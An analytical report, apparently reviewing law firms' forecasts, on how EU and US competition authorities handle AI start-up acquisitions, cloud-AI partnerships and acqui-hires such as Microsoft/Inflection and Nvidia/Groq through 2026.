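The lawyers' second forecast, that the Commission would turn to national powers, soon came true. They had named Italy, whose authority can call in a deal below its usual thresholds if the deal poses a real risk to competition there and the companies meet one of several turnover conditions. That same month, Italy used this power to call in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up with negligible revenue. It referred the deal to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and later cleared the purchase unconditionally.

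Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission had misread Article 22 and breached the Illumina judgment. It also attacked the Italian power as "loosely defined" and discretionary. Nvidia's case is harder to make because Italy, unlike France in the Grail case, had jurisdiction under its own law. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why the company had not challenged the Italian call-in in the national courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The answer could matter a good deal, because if the call-in was valid, Nvidia has to show that even a valid call-in cannot support a referral. The court had not ruled by mid-June.

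The lawsuit seems to have made the Commission cautious. Weil's *Catch me if you can part II* (2026) found that the Commission had accepted no further referrals based on call-in powers. The post correctly identified this tool, but the Commission had used it only once by about mid-2026.

Call-in powers have also spread, as the post expected. Nine member states have them, though law firms' lists differ slightly. Weil's includes Cyprus but not Bulgaria, while the list in CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms* (2026) does the reverse. Another twelve states are considering them. In *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, Boyce (2026) reports that Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition commission, said nearly every country with the power apart from Italy had called in only one merger.

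The Italian rules might have applied to Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. According to the post, one way to meet the turnover condition is for the companies to have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, which Microsoft exceeds on its own. Italy would still have had to treat the hirings as a merger and find a real risk to competition in Italy. Crowell & Moring predicted in September 2025 that an authority would soon try using a call-in to review an acqui-hire. The new call-ins that Weil describes concern taxis, medical equipment and software.

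The post's other fallback was the law on abuse of dominance. In the Towercast judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a national authority can examine a completed merger under Article 102 of the EU treaty, even if nobody had to notify it. Ysewyn and Cogoni warned that it was unclear which authorities could use this route or when buying a company would amount to an abuse.

Authorities have since tried this approach several times, with modest results. In November 2025 France imposed the first fine, €50,000 on the medical booking company Doctolib for buying a rival in 2018. The fine was small because the law had been unclear at the time of the purchase. Sweden closed its first case without acting. In 2024 the Commission began investigating an acquisition by the animal health company Zoetis, and more than two years later it had announced nothing further.

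In January 2025 Belgium went beyond Towercast by investigating a flour company's planned purchase of a competitor's business as a possible anti-competitive agreement under Article 101. That article does not require the buyer to be dominant, and this buyer had a market share of only 25% to 35%. The companies abandoned the deal, so no court has decided whether Belgium could use Article 101 this way.

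Applying Towercast to Inflection would have been hard. An authority would have had to show that Microsoft dominated a relevant market and that it abused that position by hiring the team. The authority might have started with Microsoft's strength in office software and cloud computing, but Inflection competed in neither.

The fourth forecast is the weakest. The post suggested that the judgment might increase pressure on the CMA to become a "global guardian" that reviews the deals Brussels can't. This was plausible, since the CMA had reviewed and cleared the Inflection deal two days earlier. But the CMA has since adopted an agenda of "pace, predictability, proportionality and process", as McDermott's *Q2 2026 EU and UK M&A news* (2026) reports, and the UK government has proposed narrowing the CMA's jurisdiction. The lawyers forecast pressure, not that the CMA would give in to it, so they weren't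 exactly wrong, but their forecast could have led clients to prepare for a more interventionist CMA than the one that emerged.

### Wider review or legal certainty

The argument for wider review starts from the court's concession that a young AI company can matter a great deal to competition before it earns anything. The European Competition Network (2026), made up of the Commission and the national authorities, said in a joint statement in June 2026 that turnover thresholds alone may miss harmful deals. Acqui-hires are a second gap. Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's outgoing competition chief, said in 2025 that a company's workforce should count as an asset, according to PYMNTS's *EU Steps Up Scrutiny of Big Tech 'Acquihires' in Antitrust Push* (2025).

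Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, written by competition scholars, points out a further harm, which merger reviews have mostly ignored. Hiring a rival's whole team removes a competing employer. The staff may get a large pay rise when they move, but with fewer companies competing for their skills, the new employer has less reason to treat them well afterwards.

However, companies and investors need to know whether a deal requires approval. The German test is fairly clear, and it missed the Inflection deal because the deal fell outside its known limits. A call-in power can catch such a deal because its limits are looser, but this also means that a buyer may not know whether it needs approval, or from whom, until after closing. Denmark, for example, called in Uber's purchase of the taxi company Dantaxi after Uber had completed it.

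A prohibition would also stop employees from taking jobs they want, at least for a while. The scholars therefore suggest milder remedies, such as making the buyer license technology that the new team develops, or lend some of the staff to a competitor for a few years. Lending staff would be awkward, since the engineers might refuse.

The AI cases so far give only modest support to the claim that the gap is doing serious damage. Authorities assessed the competitive effects of the Inflection and Run:ai deals and cleared both without conditions. But those clearances are weak evidence about three deals that nobody in the EU reviewed: Google's deal with Character.AI, Amazon's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Adept, and Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, whose founder Meta also hired.

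Call-in powers with strict limits would be a reasonable compromise. CMS reports that the European Competition Network's statement recommends clear deadlines, a sufficient link to the country concerned and informal guidance for companies that ask. Gray argues that the powers can reduce the burden on business if governments raise their ordinary thresholds at the same time. Ireland planned to do so in July 2026, and he expected the change to eliminate about half of its roughly 100 annual merger reviews.

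Gray warned that if Nvidia wins, several national authorities could end up reviewing the same deal at different times instead of referring it to the Commission. Companies would then lose the single review that the Court of Justice described as one of Article 22's purposes.

### What the largest platforms must report

Ysewyn and Cogoni did not mention Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act, which requires "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission has designated under the Act, to tell it about planned concentrations involving digital services or data collection. This applies however small the target is and whether or not any merger authority has to approve the deal. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are gatekeepers, but Nvidia was not one when it bought Run:ai.

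The reporting duty covers only concentrations, which excludes a minority stake or a cloud contract that does not give control. It is less clear whether the duty covers acqui-hires. Under the Commission's reasoning about Inflection, a gatekeeper that takes a rival's team and technology should report the deal, but one that shares Microsoft's view of hiring would presumably not think it had to.

Reporting a deal also doesn't give the Commission power to review or block it. The Commission passes the information to the national authorities, which can use it to request a referral under Article 22. Since the Illumina/Grail judgment, an authority with its own merger regime can request a referral only if its national law gives it jurisdiction over the deal. When the target is a start-up with little revenue, that jurisdiction will often have to come from a call-in power like Italy's.

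## The FTC's partnership study and the US argument over acqui-hires

The FTC was studying how AI partnerships worked while the CMA was working out whether they were mergers. On 25 January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel answers for a market study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to provide their contracts, explain why they had signed them, and hand over documents on governance rights and competition, along with anything they had given to other governments investigating the same subject.

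The FTC's technology staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The report covered three partnerships that the CMA had also examined. The investments totalled more than $20 billion, and the developers had promised to spend much of it with their investors.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
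|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investor gets part of its money back as cloud revenue, which FTC staff called "circular spending". This limits how much the investor can lose. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

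### What the partners gave each other

The cloud companies received equity or a share of profits, and in several cases a share of the developer's revenue. Some had the right to be consulted, and at least one had the right to advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

Some contracts also limited how developers could sell their models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not offer substantially better models to customers who came to it directly. A clause like that makes it harder for the developer to win customers from its own investor.

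In return, the developers got discounted computing power, engineering support and access to the cloud companies' customers. Some of the discounts were much larger than the advertised ones, but FTC staff did not know how they compared with discounts other customers had negotiated privately.

The most revealing documents concern the cloud companies' own models. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Executives at one cloud company, possibly the same one, agreed that it made no sense to pay for model development twice, given their investment in a partner. If they acted on that, the partnership removed a potential competitor. But all three companies now develop their own models, so any loss of competition may have been temporary.

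The FTC aggregated details and removed names to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which partnership contained which term, or how many of the stricter terms applied to the same developer. The CMA's decisions, even with redactions, are more useful for judging a particular pair of companies.

### The three concerns and the commissioners' disagreement

Staff first raised the risk that the partnerships could limit access to inputs such as computing power, which the CMA had also described. In 2023 one of the companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. In another document, a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips. These documents are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show that a company withheld capacity to protect its partner. Staff also asked whether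 the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineering talent in a few firms.

The second concern was the cost of switching to another cloud. Anthropic's September 2023 contract reportedly committed it to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Switching can also take a lot of engineering work, because software written for one type of chip may not run on another. OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

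The third issue was access to sensitive information. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. An investor could use such information to build competing products, an advantage its rivals would not have.

Staff did not decide whether any of this harmed competition or broke the law. They had collected documents from only the five companies in the partnerships, not from their rivals or customers, and they wrote that analyzing competitive effects was beyond the report's scope.

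All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the study, according to the FTC's announcement, but two objected to its discussion of the three concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the description of the partnerships but told readers to skip the speculation about their implications, or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, and suggested future work on whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech. The chair, Lina Khan, emphasised the concerns, saying that partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

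Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence. But staff had acknowledged those limits, and it's hard to see why the contract terms matter without some account of possible harm. Ferguson also took the subject seriously, writing that the FTC must stop the largest technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI innovators.

Ferguson became chairman days later, and the study's influence is hard to trace after that. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the study's significance uncertain because the new administration was emphasising AI innovation. By December, Vickers and May's *AI partnerships proliferate amid lax US antitrust scrutiny* (2025) reported that such deals were spreading and that enforcers had done little to check them.

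Covington does not seem to have commented on the orders or the report. The firm's update on Inside Privacy for the first quarter of 2024 has an entry on the FTC, which covers a proposed rule on impersonation and a blog post about AI companies quietly changing their terms of service. Its antitrust entry covers a Senate bill on pricing algorithms. Neither entry mentions the 6(b) orders. Their lack of legal effect on other companies can't explain the omission, because the update covers the blog post, which didn't change any rule either. A more likely reason is that the people who wrote the update work mostly on communications, privacy, copyright and cybersecurity.

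### Covington's March 2026 paper

Covington's Demain and Anthony warned clients that some acqui-hires might need no HSR filing. They also said that officials were still interested in these deals, "at least to some degree", after the change of administration, citing the DOJ's investigation of Google and Character.AI. But they noted that the administration had neither offered an "affirmative view" on acqui-hires nor brought an enforcement action over their effects on competition.

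The statement about enforcement was correct. It is less clear whether the administration had a view, because Ferguson described an inquiry into acqui-hires rather than a position on them. On 16 January he said the FTC was starting to examine these deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He thought no single rule would fit every deal, but that the agency might need to issue guidance.

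Mark Meador, another commissioner, had gone further the day before. He warned companies about "creative deal structures", according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He also argued that a firm might hire skilled people to keep them from its rivals, a practice he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

Covington's sentence is accurate if an "affirmative view" means an official position on when these deals are lawful or require a filing. But the paper mentions neither man's remarks, and clients would have learned more from WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (29 January 2026). WilmerHale reported both men's remarks and advised that if a deal would exceed the filing threshold as an asset purchase, clients should consider recording why they decided not to file.

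The paper also dated quickly. On 18 March, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, called acqui-hires a "red flag". The FTC official's warning about unfiled mass hirings came the next day, and on 23 March Meador compared the harm from acqui-hires to the harm from buying small, innovative companies, as MLex (2026) reported. Three days later the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acqui-hires appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting, according to Koenig (2026), in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*. The paper is dated only March, so Covington may have finished it before most of these statements. There was still no formal policy at the end of the month, but the officials were clearly not neutral.

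### Does an acqui-hire require a filing?

The FTC office that runs the HSR system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the filing rules, so buying one does not require a filing. Hiring people does not require one either. In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models. Nvidia also hired Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers. The price was about 150 times the main filing threshold, and the companies apparently did not file.

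Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal had already complained about this deal and five others in a letter to the FTC and DOJ on 4 February 2026. Torys (2026) quotes their argument that these transactions "function as de facto mergers". The senators wanted the agencies to block or reverse any that did. In March, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

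Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid a merger filing, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) illustrates the rule with Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business. In March 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion, mostly for options on the business's shares, while Toshiba placed the voting shares in a specially created company. Canon filed later, waited for clearance and then exercised the options. The agencies said Canon had really bought the business in March, since it already stood to gain or lose from the business's performance. Each company paid a $2.5 million penalty.

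FTC staff afterwards proposed treating a deal structure as an avoidance device if the benefit that motivates it comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. This test poses a problem for people who defend acqui-hires for their speed. At the American Bar Association panel in May 2026, Laura-Lucia Richter of Google called speed the main business reason for these deals, according to Cornerstone Research. Covington's Ryan Quillian said the lack of a filing and waiting period added to their appeal.

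A bad motive isn't enough, though, because the agencies must also find something reportable once they look past the form. In Canon's case they found the purchase of a company, but HSF Kramer says that in an acqui-hire they would find only a licence and some new employees, neither of which requires a filing. The firm allows one exception, since a licence may be exclusive in practice if the start-up dissolves after granting it.

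Warren and Blumenthal made the related point that other companies may still license Groq's technology, but the licence will be worth less to them as Groq falls behind without its engineers. HSF Kramer replies that Groq is still operating and can license to others. Evidence of whether competitors take such licences and get useful products from them would help settle the disagreement.

### Quillian's case against a challenge

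The agencies can challenge a deal even if it needed no filing, and Quillian spent much of his time at the panel explaining how they might try, drawing on his experience at the FTC. The other speakers were Richter, Lucy Chambers of the law firm Weil and Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School. No official spoke, and Google is a party to some of these deals, so the panel was not a particularly hostile audience for his argument.

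He began with the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which describe how the US agencies assess mergers but do not bind courts. The senators had cited Guideline 11, on partial ownership. Quillian thought it was probably irrelevant, because the buyer usually gets no voting securities and only a non-exclusive licence. He considered three others more suitable:

- **Guideline 4:** the deal eliminates a company that might have entered the market.
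- **Guideline 5:** the deal gives a firm the means to limit its rivals' access to something they need.
- **Guideline 6:** the deal entrenches a dominant position.

He is right about the usual deal, but Meta's deal with Scale AI is an exception because Meta took a 49% stake. He also conceded quite a lot by accepting that three guidelines fit better. One of them, Guideline 5, covers the worry about scarce engineers that FTC staff raised in their partnership study.

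It is harder to find a law that the deal breaks. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers only acquisitions, and Quillian objects that an acqui-hire often transfers no shares or assets. The opposing view is that a team and a licence can together amount to a business. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, describes the buyer as extracting a start-up's value without becoming its owner. According to Haekens, only four people reportedly still worked at Adept about a year after its deal with Amazon.

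Other cases fit this description less well. Only 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees went to Google. The company survived but stopped developing its own models because it could not afford to train them. Google also hired the founders and core engineers of Windsurf, a coding start-up, but about 250 people stayed, and another AI company then bought the business. A court would have to examine what each buyer took and what the start-up could still do.

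European authorities found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, but their findings are of limited help to US enforcers because EU law covers control that a company gains "by contract or by any other means", while section 7 requires an acquisition of shares or assets. However, the FTC's position on non-exclusive licences is an interpretation of the filing rules. It doesn't settle what a court would count as an asset under section 7, so Quillian's objection is strong but not conclusive.

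Quillian had other objections to the remaining laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An acqui-hire involves an agreement, but he considered the harm too speculative. That criticism has less force under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which concerns what a deal *may* do to competition. He said courts doubt that section 5 of the FTC Act reaches much beyond the other antitrust laws, although its ban on unfair methods of competition sounds broader.

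The head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition had publicly suggested that the agency could also require filings by treating people as "assets". Quillian replied that labor is not a commodity, as section 6 of the Clayton Act says. Congress wrote that section largely to protect unions from antitrust suits, so it may not determine what counts as an asset in a merger. Still, employees can resign, so it would be strange to read the law as treating them as something a company owns and can sell. The agencies would do better to argue that the buyer acquired know-how and a working business, and to use the hirings as evidence.

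### Workers and start-up investors

Quillian also thought the FTC was in an "awkward position" because it says it wants workers to move freely between employers, but blocking a mass hiring would restrict them. Richter added that these deals often release staff from agreements not to work for a competitor.

The conflict is real but narrower than Quillian suggests. Blocking an ordinary takeover can also cost employees a large payout, and few people consider that a reason to abandon merger control. The agencies could challenge the licence or the payment to the start-up and leave individuals free to change jobs. That might still end the deal, since the start-up's investors would have less reason to agree to it.

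Haekens cites research that supports the worry about losing a competing employer, but that research concerns purchases of whole companies. The theory seems weaker for the newer kind of acqui-hire, because employees negotiate directly with the buyer, which Haekens notes gives them more bargaining power. Richter similarly said that the theory is hard to reconcile with complaints about how much AI engineers earn.

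On talent hoarding, Stanton gave the panel's only figure: employees who arrive through acqui-hires are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than direct hires. He thought this undermined the claim that large firms lock talent away. But if 12% of direct hires left each year, 15% of acqui-hired staff would leave, and 85% would still be there after a year. By the time the others left, their start-up might have stopped competing. Turnover would probably also be higher if a buyer hired people it had no real use for. Cornerstone Research's summary does not name the study behind the figure or say which kind of acqui-hire it covers, so the figure is weak evidence either way.

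Quillian and Stanton both warned that more scrutiny could discourage investment in start-ups by closing off a way for investors to get their money back. Haekens sees a danger in the deals themselves, because venture capitalists back particular founders, who may then leave for a large company. Inflection's investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. That is a poor return on a successful start-up, which suggests that these deals sometimes serve mainly to spare investors a loss.

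Much therefore depends on what would have happened to the start-up otherwise. Haekens accepts that hiring the staff of a company that was about to fail does no harm to competition. Richter argued that many of these start-ups may lack the resources to compete alone, and Stanton stressed how often even innovative ones fail. That may well be true of Adept, but it is harder to believe of Groq, given what Nvidia paid. The cases differ, so the case-by-case review Stanton recommended makes sense. Such review requires evidence, however, and without a filing the agencies may start collecting it only after the team has moved.

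### US action by December 2026

The DOJ has not announced an outcome in its investigation of Google and Character.AI. Neither US agency appears to have sued over an acqui-hire by December 2026, and the guidance Ferguson mentioned does not seem to have appeared. On 25 March 2026 the agencies asked the public how to improve the merger notification form, and Hedger (2026) responded in *Comment of NetChoice* on behalf of a trade association of online businesses. Improving the form would not settle whether companies must file it for an acqui-hire.
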